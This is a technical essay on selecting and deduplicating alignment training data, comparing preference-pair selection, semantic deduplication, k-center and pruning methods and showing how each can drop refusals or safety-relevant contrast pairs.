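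The distance between two responses is not enough to choose good preference pairs, because the result also depends on which response is labelled as preferred. In one experiment, responses from a Gemma model and a Mistral model were paired, and the same pairs were labelled in two ways. When a reward model chose the preferred response, training raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a small Llama 3.2 model from 14.15% to 20.01%. When the Gemma response was always labelled as preferred, training lowered the win rate from 14.15% to 10.31%. Both datasets contained the same pairs, so any score based only on the similarity of the responses would have been the same for both.

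According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO depends most on the quality of the preferred response, and a larger contrast between responses helps mainly because it tends to come with a better preferred response. If that explains *REAL*'s results, a developer might do better to assess the preferred response directly, although for a request to locate a phone, this would require reading the prompt.

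### Why studies disagree about difficult pairs

Findings also conflict on whether difficult preference pairs help or hurt, partly because papers define "difficult" differently. *REAL* counts a pair as difficult when its responses are alike. Other methods use the term for pairs where a model has trouble predicting which response annotators preferred, and they calculate this with the prompt included.

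*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with DPO on half of a dataset and calculating the loss on each pair in the other half. Gao and colleagues repeated this with three random splits, averaged the losses for each pair and treated pairs with a high loss as difficult. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the easier half of UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, and 15.1% when trained on the whole dataset. The best share of the data to keep grew with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that the most difficult pairs are too hard for a small model to learn.

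They also argue that wrong labels are not the main cause, because reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline. That test is weak, since reversing every label in that group also spoils the correct ones. A better test used a reward model to reverse only the labels that looked wrong, which raised the win rate from 15.1% to just 15.4%.

A pair can be easy by *REAL*'s definition and difficult by this one. In one of the pairs with the highest loss, the prompt asks for a single line of text to be punctuated. The response labelled preferred adds a long description of a coastal ferry route, while the rejected response only punctuates the line. The label is probably wrong, which would explain the high loss. But the responses differ greatly, so *REAL* would probably class the pair as easy and keep it.

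Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Gao and colleagues, and here the definitions are nearly the same. Both use the quantity inside the DPO loss:

$$g = \beta\,[\,d(x, y_w) - d(x, y_l)\,]$$

A large positive $g$ means that a model has learned to favour the preferred response. The loss falls as $g$ rises, from 2.13 at $g = -2$ to 0.13 at $g = 2$. Gao and colleagues discard pairs with a high loss, and therefore a low $g$, whereas Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest $g$. If both methods used the same model to calculate $g$, the first would discard the pairs that the second keeps.

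Gao and colleagues choose pairs using versions of the model they intend to train, whereas Qi and colleagues use a separate model that has already been through preference training. A pair that counts as too difficult with the first kind of model may count as informative with the second. Qi and colleagues compared the two methods on UltraFeedback, keeping only 10% of the data for each, and got a win rate of 18.41% with their own method and 16.69% with Gao and colleagues' method. Gao and colleagues had kept half the data, and had found that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which method is better when each keeps its preferred share of the data.

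Qi and colleagues justify their choice by the strength of the training signal. DPO gives a pair more weight when $g$ is low. But the size of the update also depends on how much changing the model changes $g$. If two responses are identical, $g$ is always 0 and the model learns nothing from the pair, despite its high weight. Their theoretical argument also assumes that $g$ is not negative, but their ranking puts the most negative values first, so it can select mislabelled pairs.

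Even so, their results include some safety evidence in favour of difficult pairs. They trained reward models on the selected 10% of four datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model rates the better of two responses higher. On the safety questions, models trained on the selected data scored higher every time than those trained on the full data or a random 10%. For the Skywork dataset, accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 80.1% for the full data and 77.8% for the random subset. These are scores for reward models, so they don't show how a chat model trained on the same pairs would respond to harmful requests.

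On Skywork, however, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with the full data to 61.4%. Most of the drop came from using so little data, because a random 10% gave 63.4%. Gao and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they removed difficult pairs. Mistral 7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after DPO on all the data, but 14.5% after DPO on the easier half. They attribute this partly to the loss of difficult mathematical examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of half brought the score back to 28.6%. Training on selected data can thus improve general conversation while weakening a particular ability, and a model could lose sensitivity to context in the same way.

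In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that pairs with medium influence are the most useful. They estimated each pair's influence, meaning how much training on it would reduce the loss on a separate validation set, and divided 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by influence. Further training on the low-influence group worsened results on test pairs. The high-influence group helped at first but then led to overfitting, while the middle group gave steady improvement.

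Calculating influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a model with 1 billion parameters. A faster substitute, LossDiff-IRM, took five minutes. It combines $g$ with the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a version also trained on the validation set. The method keeps a pair only if both numbers fall in their middle ranges. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 64% of the data, and the trained model beat its earlier version in 84.0% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts. Training on all the data gave 77.6%, and training only on the discarded pairs gave 64.3%.

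Zhang and colleagues found that a preference pair can help one model and harm another, and that models from the same family share more of their selected pairs than models from different families. But Qi and colleagues conclude that models largely agree on which pairs are difficult, because three scoring models led to similar RewardBench results (75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0%). The three models could have selected different pairs and still led to similar results, so the findings may be compatible.

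| Method | What it measures | Uses the prompt | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REAL* | Similarity of the two responses | No | Dissimilar pairs |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss under models trained on other pairs | Yes | Low-loss pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | $g$ under a separate aligned model | Yes | Pairs with the lowest $g$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | $g$ and a difference in loss | Yes | Pairs in the middle of both ranges |

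Selecting pairs with a score that uses the prompt can still remove a safety distinction from the training data. Suppose a model has learned to give directions after both phone prompts, so that $g$ is 2 for the lost-phone pair and −2 for the former-partner pair. Gao and colleagues' method would tend to drop the former-partner pair, which could correct the model. Qi and colleagues' method would tend to keep that pair but drop the lost-phone one, which might lead to over-refusal. LossDiff-IRM could drop both if they fell outside its middle ranges. *REAL* would probably keep both, even though it never uses the prompt.

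## Removing near-duplicate examples

Deduplication compares examples across the whole pool, whereas *REAL* compares two responses to the same prompt. Deduplication can therefore remove a response because it resembles one that someone else received. Developers routinely deduplicate pretraining data, and some also deduplicate alignment data. Whether this loses a safety distinction depends largely on which text they compare.

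### Exact, overlap-based and semantic methods

Exact deduplication removes identical texts. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that computes a short fingerprint of each example and drops any example whose fingerprint has already appeared. For supervised fine-tuning, the fingerprint covers the prompt and response together, so the library would keep both copies of the phone directions because they follow different prompts.

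Other exact methods look for repeated passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes one that removes repeated runs of at least 50 tokens from pretraining text. If applied to dialogues, this method could cut the directions out of one conversation and leave a prompt with no answer.

Overlap-based deduplication also catches texts that are nearly identical. It breaks each text into small pieces, such as words, and divides the number of distinct pieces two texts share by the number found in either. If two prompts share 40 distinct words and each has 2 that the other lacks, the overlap is 40/44, or 0.91. MinHash estimates this overlap from fingerprints of the texts, which is much faster than comparing them in full. The library of Bhattacharjee and colleagues uses three-character sequences as its pieces and a default threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, two long prompts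 about finding a phone could count as duplicates even if they differed in whose phone it was.

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings, so it can match paraphrases that share few words. It can also tell apart some texts that share many words. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a set of prompts for image generators, reports using embeddings instead of MinHash because many of the prompts shared a template but differed in important details.

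### How SemDeDup works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used semantic method in *SemDeDup*. It has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every example with an existing model.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Within each cluster, calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, and treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
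4. Keep one example from each group of duplicates and remove the rest.

Clustering makes the method computationally feasible. For 440 million images, it reduced the number of comparisons from about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ to $4.6 \times 10^{12}$, but the method misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

The last step is open to interpretation, because two examples can both be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose three embeddings $a$, $b$ and $c$ point at angles of 0°, 20° and 40°. The similarity is 0.94 between neighbours but only 0.77 between $a$ and $c$. With a threshold of 0.9, a program that puts all linked examples in one group keeps one of the three. A program that goes through them in order, rejecting only those too similar to one it has kept, keeps $a$ and $c$ if it starts with $a$, but only $b$ if it starts with $b$.

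Abbas and colleagues tried different thresholds on 10% of the clusters and chose one to reach a target dataset size. A threshold chosen this way reflects how much data the developer wants to keep, and it may be too loose to separate examples that need different treatment.

### What deduplication improves

Most of the evidence comes from images and pretraining text. Abbas and colleagues trained CLIP, a type of model that matches images to captions, on LAION-440M, a collection of captioned images from the web. Removing 37% of the data did not lower accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and removing half lowered it only from 68.7% to 68.3%. Removing data at random lowered accuracy much more. The collection was highly repetitive, with one cluster containing about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag.

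The gains were smaller for C4, a collection of web text from which earlier filtering had removed many repeats. Training for longer on a pruned set matched the performance of training on the full set and used 10–15% less computation. Many of the duplicates were templated texts that differed only in a place or a name.

Deduplication also makes models less likely to reproduce their training data. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites findings that deduplication reduces memorisation and makes private data considerably harder to extract. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes near-duplicates from pretraining data to reduce memorisation. Deduplication also makes test scores more reliable, since near-duplicates shared between training and test data can inflate them, as *SEDD* (2025) points out.

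These are good reasons to remove copies, but none of the results measures refusals. A model may learn more from extra copies of a refusal than from extra copies of a flag, which teach it little, because each refusal can follow a different request.

### Embedding only the responses

Suppose a pool of 10,000 records contains 600 refusals in 20 stock wordings, with 30 near-identical copies of each. A developer embeds only the responses and deduplicates them with a similarity threshold that merges the copies but keeps the 20 wordings apart. The filter keeps one copy of each wording. If it removes nothing else, 9,420 records remain, and refusals fall from 6% of the data to about 0.2%. A threshold loose enough to merge the wordings too would leave only one refusal.

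Deduplication can greatly reduce the share of harmful prompts that are paired with refusals. Suppose 500 of the 600 refusals follow harmful prompts, and another 50 harmful prompts in the pool have compliant answers, all worded differently. Before deduplication, 91% of the harmful prompts are paired with refusals. If the filter chooses the survivors at random, about 17 of the 500 refusals remain alongside the 50 compliant answers, and the share falls to 25%.

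The discarded refusals are redundant as text, but the training set also loses their prompts, which teach the model what to refuse. Twenty refusals are also very few compared with the smallest safety set that Bianchi and colleagues tested, which had 100 examples.

Rebalancing afterwards can't easily repair the loss. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a sampler that restores target proportions by removing examples from oversized categories. To bring 20 refusals back up to 6%, it would have to shrink the whole dataset to 333 examples. But the library issues a warning when a category falls short of its target and saves every rejected example, so a developer could find the missing refusals and put them back.

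Deduplication would remove fewer refusals if their wording varied more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes fine-tuning data with several refusal strategies, including directing people to suicide-prevention helplines. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds explicit response modes, such as refusing with a brief explanation or answering only the harmless part of a request. Such responses vary more in wording than a single stock sentence, although a helpline message could also become a template.

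Some developers limit refusals or apologies in their training data. In *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe strictly controlling the proportion of refusals because too many make a model less useful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes balancing the share of examples with phrases such as "I'm sorry" to make the model less apologetic. Deduplicating by response alone afterwards could unintentionally undo this balance.

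### Embedding only the prompts

Comparing prompts avoids this collapse, because refusals of different requests have different prompts. But the filter may treat the two halves of a contrast pair, such as the lost-phone and former-partner prompts, as duplicates and remove one, so that the model is trained on only the directions or only the refusal.

Similar questions with different answers are common enough to affect ordinary datasets. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that a set of factual questions contained 119 about the founding dates of different Colombian municipalities. Removing many of them makes sense for a varied test of knowledge, even though each has its own answer. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes removing families of prompts with unusually long shared openings, which often differ only in a few names or numbers. At one stage this reduced 111,643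 examples to 93,570. Contrast pairs also often differ in only a few words. Annotators for *LLM360 K2* (2025) wrote harmless questions that closely resembled attack prompts to reduce over-refusal. A filter on prompts could remove such questions because of the resemblance that makes them useful.

Negation is a measurable case of the problem, since a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine embedding models to compare a sentence about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. Similarity to the negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97, and similarity to the paraphrase from 0.82 to 0.95. A threshold of 0.92, which appears in an example configuration for the library of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, would merge the sentence with its negation under all nine models, but with its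 paraphrase under only three.

This example is worse than average. In a larger test, Cao found that when people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, a sentence's embedding was closer to its partner's than to that of its own negation in 77% of cases. When the pair was rated only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time. Negation therefore affects embeddings, but less than topic and wording do.

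*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) helps to explain why. In the text half of a model that matches images to text, adding "not" moved an embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of its length. The embedding therefore contains information about the negation, but cosine similarity barely reflects it, because two embeddings of length 1 that are 0.31 apart still have a similarity of $1 - 0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95.

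Cao therefore changes how the similarity score weighs the embedding's entries, without changing the model. For each entry $k$, the method takes the amount it adds to a sentence's similarity with a paraphrase and subtracts the amount it adds to the similarity with a negation. Averaging this difference over many sentences gives $\bar v_k$, and the entry's weight is proportional to $e^{a \bar v_k}$, where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. Entries that distinguish paraphrases from negations then count for more. This significantly improved performance on negation tests. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains the embedding model further on examples written by a language model, which takes more compute.

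These studies measured negation, and a change of purpose may be easier or harder to detect. It can add several informative words, as in "My former partner has cut off contact", or almost no information, as when "my phone" becomes "her phone". *OpenSafeIntent* would suit a direct measurement because Uppaal and colleagues varied only the framing of intent within each set of prompts, keeping the task, specificity and complexity the same. A developer could embed the benign and malicious versions and count how many pairs exceed the similarity threshold. The same prompts could supply the training examples for Cao's reweighting, though that would be a new use of the method.

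### Embedding the whole dialogue

Embedding the prompt and response together uses all the information, but the longer part can dominate. A simplified calculation shows by how much. Suppose the embedding of a dialogue is an average over its tokens, and the response makes up a share $w$ of them. If two dialogues have the same response but completely unrelated prompts, and each part has an embedding of length 1 with a similarity of 0 to the other parts, the similarity of the two dialogues is

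$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + (1-w)^2}$$

The table applies this formula to a short refusal and to the average lengths in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

| Example | Prompt or context | Response | Similarity with unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stock refusal (invented) | 45 tokens | 10 tokens | 0.05 |
| Average preference example | 45 tokens | 284 tokens | 0.98 |
| Average fine-tuning example | 536 tokens | 310 tokens | 0.25 |

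Real similarities would be higher, since unrelated texts seldom score 0 and a token's embedding depends on the text around it, but the pattern is still useful. Dialogues with different prompts and the same stock refusal stay well apart, so embedding whole dialogues largely prevents the refusal collapse. But if two dialogues have short prompts and share a long response, the filter would merge them regardless of the prompts' content.

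A contrast pair of a long answer and a short refusal is fairly safe from removal. Even if the prompts have a similarity of 0.95, the same calculation gives about 0.14 for the two dialogues with the 284-token answer and the 10-token refusal. Pairs whose correct responses share most of their text are at greater risk. For example, one response might give full directions and the other the same general advice without the step that helps a stalker. The response mode in *Nemotron 3 Super* that answers only the harmless part of a request could produce such pairs.

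Long contexts create another problem, because many embedding models process only a limited number of tokens. An example configuration in NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, the guide to a tool based on SemDeDup, sets the limit at 512. General English examples in Llama 3's fine-tuning data average 657 tokens of context before the final response. If the program cuts an example of that length off at 512 tokens, it drops the final response, and the method in effect compares only prompts.

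Splitting the text into chunks avoids the cut-off. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes embedding each 512-token chunk of a long document separately and averaging the embeddings. But averaging dilutes a decisive sentence, because in a ten-chunk document the chunk containing that sentence contributes a tenth of the average.

### What published pipelines embed

Developers differ on which text to compare.

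| Pipeline | Text it compares | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Complete dialogues | Not given |
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts | A series of increasing thresholds |
| *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* | Prompts | 0.9 |

For Llama 3, Meta's developers clustered dialogues with RoBERTa, an older language model, and sorted each cluster by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. They then filtered each cluster from the highest score down, much as Liu and colleagues did, keeping the higher-scoring of any two near-duplicates. This is sensible for general training, but it could keep a dialogue with detailed directions and drop one with a simple refusal if the filter treated the two as near-duplicates.

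Lin and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings capture the overall meaning of a prompt but blur differences between instructions. They trained their own embedding model to place prompts with similar task templates close together, and report significantly better results than with the original method while using half the data. Their model helps to collect a wide range of tasks, but it might make contrast pairs harder to separate, since the two prompts in a pair often share a template and differ only in the details.

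Some pipelines remove duplicates before any responses are generated. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes removing duplicate instructions before generating preferred and rejected responses, in a dataset aimed at style rather than safety. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an even earlier step, which uses a threshold of 0.7 when comparing the web passages from which a model will later write prompts and answers. Neither step can remove near-duplicate refusals, but a filter on instructions can still remove one prompt from a contrast pair.

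The thresholds are not directly comparable, because embedding models' similarity scores fall in different ranges. In Cao's tests, the E5 models gave similarities of 0.6 to 1 even to sentences that people rated as having little in common. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looked for copies of test problems in training data, found a threshold of 0.5 to 0.6 practical with its own embeddings. Copying a threshold from another pipeline without its embedding model could therefore remove far more or far less data than intended.

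Even with a suitable model, a fixed similarity threshold can remove the wrong examples. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that replacing the threshold with a weighted vote for borderline pairs preserved more specialised technical documents in a pretraining corpus.

### A hidden loss in image data

*FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measured case of deduplication harming some groups while the average score stays nearly the same. The researchers trained CLIP models on LAION-400M, once with all the available data and once after SemDeDup removed half. The results differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on six standard measures of image recognition and retrieval.

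They then tested how well each model recognised 52 occupations and other roles in photographs of people. For each role, they calculated the share of photographs the model labelled correctly in each of two groups, such as people who looked masculine and people who looked feminine, and took the difference.

| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct label in top five | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
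| Gender gap, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender gap, worst role | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin-tone gap, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin-tone gap, worst role | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Age gap (middle-aged and young), average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Age gap (middle-aged and young), worst role | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |

With SemDeDup, the average and worst gender gaps both grew. The average skin-tone gap grew while the worst one shrank, and both age gaps shrank. The comparison uses one trained model for each dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. A separate test of image search also showed larger gender disparities after deduplication, which makes the gender result more convincing.

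FairDeDup, the repair by Slyman and colleagues, uses the same embeddings, clusters and threshold, and changes only which member of each duplicate group is kept. The developer first lists the concepts to protect. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of attributes such as age, gender and skin tone, and represented each combination by the average embedding of three short captions. As the program works through a cluster, it tracks how strongly the images kept so far match each concept. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the concept those images match least.

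This barely lowers scores on standard benchmarks. Abbas and colleagues had already found that ImageNet accuracy hardly changed whether SemDeDup kept the most typical image, the least typical or a random one. But the choice affects who appears in the data. When Slyman and colleagues deduplicated a labelled set of photographs, the share showing people outside the majority gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup, but only to 32.3% with FairDeDup. Models trained with FairDeDup also had smaller gender and skin-tone gaps than those trained with SemDeDup, though FairDeDup widened the average gap between young and middle-aged people.

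The repair can't balance two groups that k-means has placed in separate clusters, and it inherits any bias in the embedding model.

### What carries over to dialogue

With alignment data too, a deduplicated dataset can match the original on average scores and still produce worse results in some cases, but the size of the loss can be very different. SemDeDup reduced the share of people outside the majority gender category by one percentage point, whereas the invented example lost 97% of its refusals, because stock refusals are far more alike than photographs of people.

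Ignoring part of each record is also riskier with dialogues than with image-caption pairs. Abbas and colleagues compared only the images in LAION, but duplicate images often had very similar captions, so dropping one of the pairs usually lost little. In dialogue data, two identical responses may follow prompts that need opposite treatment. One precaution is to use embeddings only to find candidate duplicates, then compare the rest of each record. *SieveIVF* (2026) describes this arrangement for multimodal pretraining data, where a later filter can compare the question-and-answer text that accompanies each item.

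FairDeDup's fix would help only partly. For the 600 refusals, it could choose 20 whose prompts cover a wide range of harms, but it would still discard the other 580. It couldn't keep both examples in a contrast pair that the filter had placed in one group, because it keeps only one example per group. To keep both, a developer would have to change the grouping, for instance by never grouping an example that complies with one that refuses. That rule wouldn't keep any more of the stock refusals, since all of them refuse. Keeping more of those would require comparing their prompts as well, or keeping more than one example per group.

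## Choosing a varied or difficult subset

Developers often go beyond removing near-duplicates and choose a subset of a fixed size, such as 10,000 examples out of 300,000. Some methods pick examples spread widely across the pool, and others pick examples that are difficult for a model. Researchers developed many of these methods for image classification. Most take the input into account, so they aren't prompt-agnostic, but they can still lose a safety distinction that depends on context.

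### Covering the pool with k-center selection

K-center selection looks for $k$ examples such that nothing in the pool is far from a kept example. The covering radius is the largest distance from any example to the nearest kept one, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Finding the best set takes too long for a large pool, so developers usually build one greedily:

1. Keep any one example.
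2. Measure how far each remaining example is from its nearest kept example.
3. Keep the example for which that distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset is full.

The greedy radius is at most twice the smallest possible radius. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) used k-center selection to choose which images people should label. On three image datasets, this led to higher accuracy than choosing images at random or choosing those the model was least sure about.

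They also proved a guarantee. It assumes that the trained model has zero loss on the kept examples, and that both the loss and the probability of each label change smoothly across the space. "Smoothly" means that moving a distance $d$ changes the value by at most $\lambda d$, for some constant $\lambda$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, the average loss over all $n$ examples in the pool is at most

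$$\delta\,(\lambda_l + \lambda_p L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the covering radius, $\lambda_l$ and $\lambda_p$ are the constants for the loss and the label probabilities, $L$ is the largest possible loss and $C$ is the number of labels. The last term shrinks as the pool grows, so a small radius guarantees a low average loss. Intuitively, a model that is right about one example should be nearly right about its neighbours, because they probably have the same label.

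### How a contrast pair breaks the guarantee

For alignment data, the label could be whether the model should answer or refuse a prompt. Suppose a pool has five prompts with these invented embeddings.

| Prompt | Embedding | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Find my lost phone | (0, 0) | Answer |
| Find my former partner's phone | (0.1, 0) | Refuse |
| Bake bread | (4, 0) | Answer |
| Bake a cake | (4, 1) | Answer |
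| Fill in a tax return | (0, 3) | Answer |

If the greedy method starts with the lost phone, it next keeps the cake (4.12 away), then the tax return (3 from the nearest kept prompt) and then the bread (1 away). With a budget of four, it leaves out only the former partner's phone. All four kept prompts call for an answer, so the subset has no examples that train the model to refuse, even though its covering radius of 0.1 suggests excellent coverage.

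The guarantee doesn't help here because the right treatment isn't smooth. The probability that refusal is right goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, so $\lambda_p$ is at least 10. With two labels and a maximum loss of 1, the bound is at least $0.1 \times 10 \times 1 \times 2 = 2$. This is above the maximum loss, so the bound rules nothing out. Moving the two prompts closer together wouldn't change this, because halving the distance would halve the radius but double the slope.

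Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the average loss. In a pool of 10,000 prompts, 50 of them like the former partner's, a model that got those 50 wrong and the rest right would have an average loss of 0.005.

As with deduplication, the result depends on what the developer embeds. Sener and Savarese had no labels yet, so they could compare only the images. With alignment data, embedding each prompt with its response would usually let k-center selection keep both long directions and a short refusal, while embedding only the responses would usually keep only one copy of each stock refusal.

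Alignment research has already used k-center selection, though to choose test prompts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 prompts that force a model to choose between two values, then used the greedy method to select a varied subset. They stopped when the next prompt was within a distance of 0.4 of one already kept, which left about 300,000. They found that two prompts at that distance typically share a topic but may still lead models to behave differently.

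So they also tried multiplying each distance by how much twelve models' responses differed, so that contested prompts counted as farther apart. This would help with borderline requests, but not with a clear contrast pair. If all twelve models gave directions for finding the lost phone and refused to find the former partner's, disagreement would be low for both prompts.

### The DEITA recipe

DEITA, a 2023 method from Liu and colleagues, ranks examples by complexity times quality and skips near neighbours of those already kept. They built the complexity scorer the same way as the quality scorer, except that ChatGPT made instructions harder instead of making responses better. ChatGPT ranked the versions of each instruction side by side, because it tended to give similar scores when it scored instructions one at a time.

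The threshold of 0.9 makes sense only as a limit on similarity, but the paper gives it as a limit on distance in both the text and the algorithm. As printed, the rule would accept an exact copy, at distance 0, and reject an unrelated text at distance 0.95.

With 6,000 examples, DEITA scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection. In a separate test of the similarity filter, the scores were 6.17 with the filter and 5.82 with random selection. By 2026, DEITA had become a baseline for newer methods, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports that DEITA performed worse than its own method at every subset size.

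In DEITA, the ranking may exclude more refusals than the filter does. The program stops when the subset is full, so it never considers examples far down the list. A one-line refusal of a simple request would probably score low on both complexity and quality, and the subset has room for only 6,000 of the 300,000 examples, so only those with high scores are included.

### Scores for difficult examples

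Data pruning usually removes the examples that a model learns most easily. *Data Pruning* (2026) describes this as the best approach when data is plentiful. Three common scores measure difficulty in different ways, and all were designed for classification.

**EL2N** measures how wrong the model is early in training. For an input $x$ with label $y$, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, define it as

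$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

where $p(x)$ lists the model's probability for each class, $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the average is over several training runs. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.37 when the first class is correct and 1.16 when the third is.

**The forgetting count** is the number of times during training that the model goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong.

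**Dynamic uncertainty** is the variance of the model's probability for the correct class over a few consecutive passes through the data, averaged over training.

Paul and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by removing the images with the lowest EL2N scores. Accuracy rose slightly when they removed half the images but fell sharply when they removed much more. They suspect that keeping only the hardest examples, those with the highest scores, can exclude an entire subpopulation. Leaving out a few of the highest-scoring examples also improved accuracy, especially when some labels were wrong.

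### Good averages and lost classes

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, tested whether pruning harms some image classes more than others. They compared EL2N, forgetting counts, dynamic uncertainty, k-center selection and other methods by average accuracy and accuracy on the worst class.

Dynamic uncertainty had the largest gap between average and worst-class accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, it arguably gave the best average accuracy with a VGG-19 network, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor. When it kept 10% of the data, it removed entire classes, while random selection would have kept about 50 images of each.

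The method tended to prune the most examples from the classes on which a model trained on all the data was least accurate. This may be because a model that never learns a class gives it a low probability throughout training. The variance of that probability is then also low, so the method treats the class as uninformative. Pruning a class heavily can have little effect on average accuracy because each class makes up only 1% of the test images.

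### The two-Gaussian example

Vysogorets and colleagues use a small mathematical example to show why the proportions of the classes matter. Two classes are equally common, and each example is a single number. Numbers in the narrow class follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Those in the wide class have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier picks a threshold $t$ and assigns everything above it to the wide class. The error rates are

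$$\text{narrow: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-t}{0.5}\right) \qquad \text{wide: } \Phi(t - 1)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The average error is lowest at a threshold of about −0.17, where the error is 4.8% for the narrow class and 12.1% for the wide one. The worse of the two errors is lowest when they are equal, which happens at $t = -1/3$, where both are 9.1%. Moving the threshold there raises the average error only from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

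Ordinary training minimises the average error on its training data, so a developer can move the threshold by changing the class proportions. The threshold that minimises average error becomes −1/3 when the ratio of narrow to wide examples equals the ratio of their standard deviations, 0.5 to 1. A developer who starts with 200 examples of each class and wants to keep half the data would choose about 67 narrow and 133 wide examples, at random within each class.

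It matters here that the examples are removed at random. Another pruning method removes the most typical examples, those closest to the mean of their class. To remove half the data, it would delete everything within about 0.46 of either mean, which is about 64% of the narrow class and 36% of the wide one. The remaining proportions are close to the ideal ratio, but the threshold hardly moves because it depends on the examples near the boundary, around −0.17, and the method removes none of those. Random pruning with the same proportions thins out the narrow class everywhere, including near the boundary, so the threshold moves to about −0.31, with errors of 8.3% and 9.5%.

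### Quotas for each class

Standard deviations are hard to estimate for real images, so DRoP sets its quotas by error rate. The developer trains a model on all the data and measures its accuracy $r_k$ on held-out examples of each class $k$. To keep a fraction $d$ of the pool, DRoP keeps this fraction of class $k$:

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1 - r_k)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average error rate over classes, weighted by class size. Suppose two classes have 500 images each, with accuracies of 90% and 60%, and the developer wants to keep half. Then $Z = 0.25$, and DRoP keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one, or 100 and 400 images. To keep 70% overall, the formula would call for 112% of the harder class. DRoP then keeps all 500 of its images and gives the other 60 places to the easier class, which ends up with 200.

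DRoP chooses examples at random within each class. Training VGG-19 on half of CIFAR-100 chosen this way raised its worst-class accuracy from 35.8% with all the data to 45.4%, and lowered its average accuracy by less than 6 points. Using EL2N or another score to choose within DRoP's quotas often worked better than using the score alone, but choosing at random within those quotas worked better still. Random choice also often beat a score when it kept the same proportion of each class as the score did. This fits the Gaussian example. The scores already pruned easy classes more heavily, but their choices within each class undid some of the benefit.

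### From hard classes to rare contexts

In alignment data, rare contexts are analogous to hard classes. A context is a kind of situation that changes the right response, such as wanting to find the phone of someone who has cut off contact. Average accuracy corresponds to a general benchmark score, and worst-class accuracy corresponds to how often the model responds correctly in the context it handles worst. A class quota corresponds to a quota of examples for each context.

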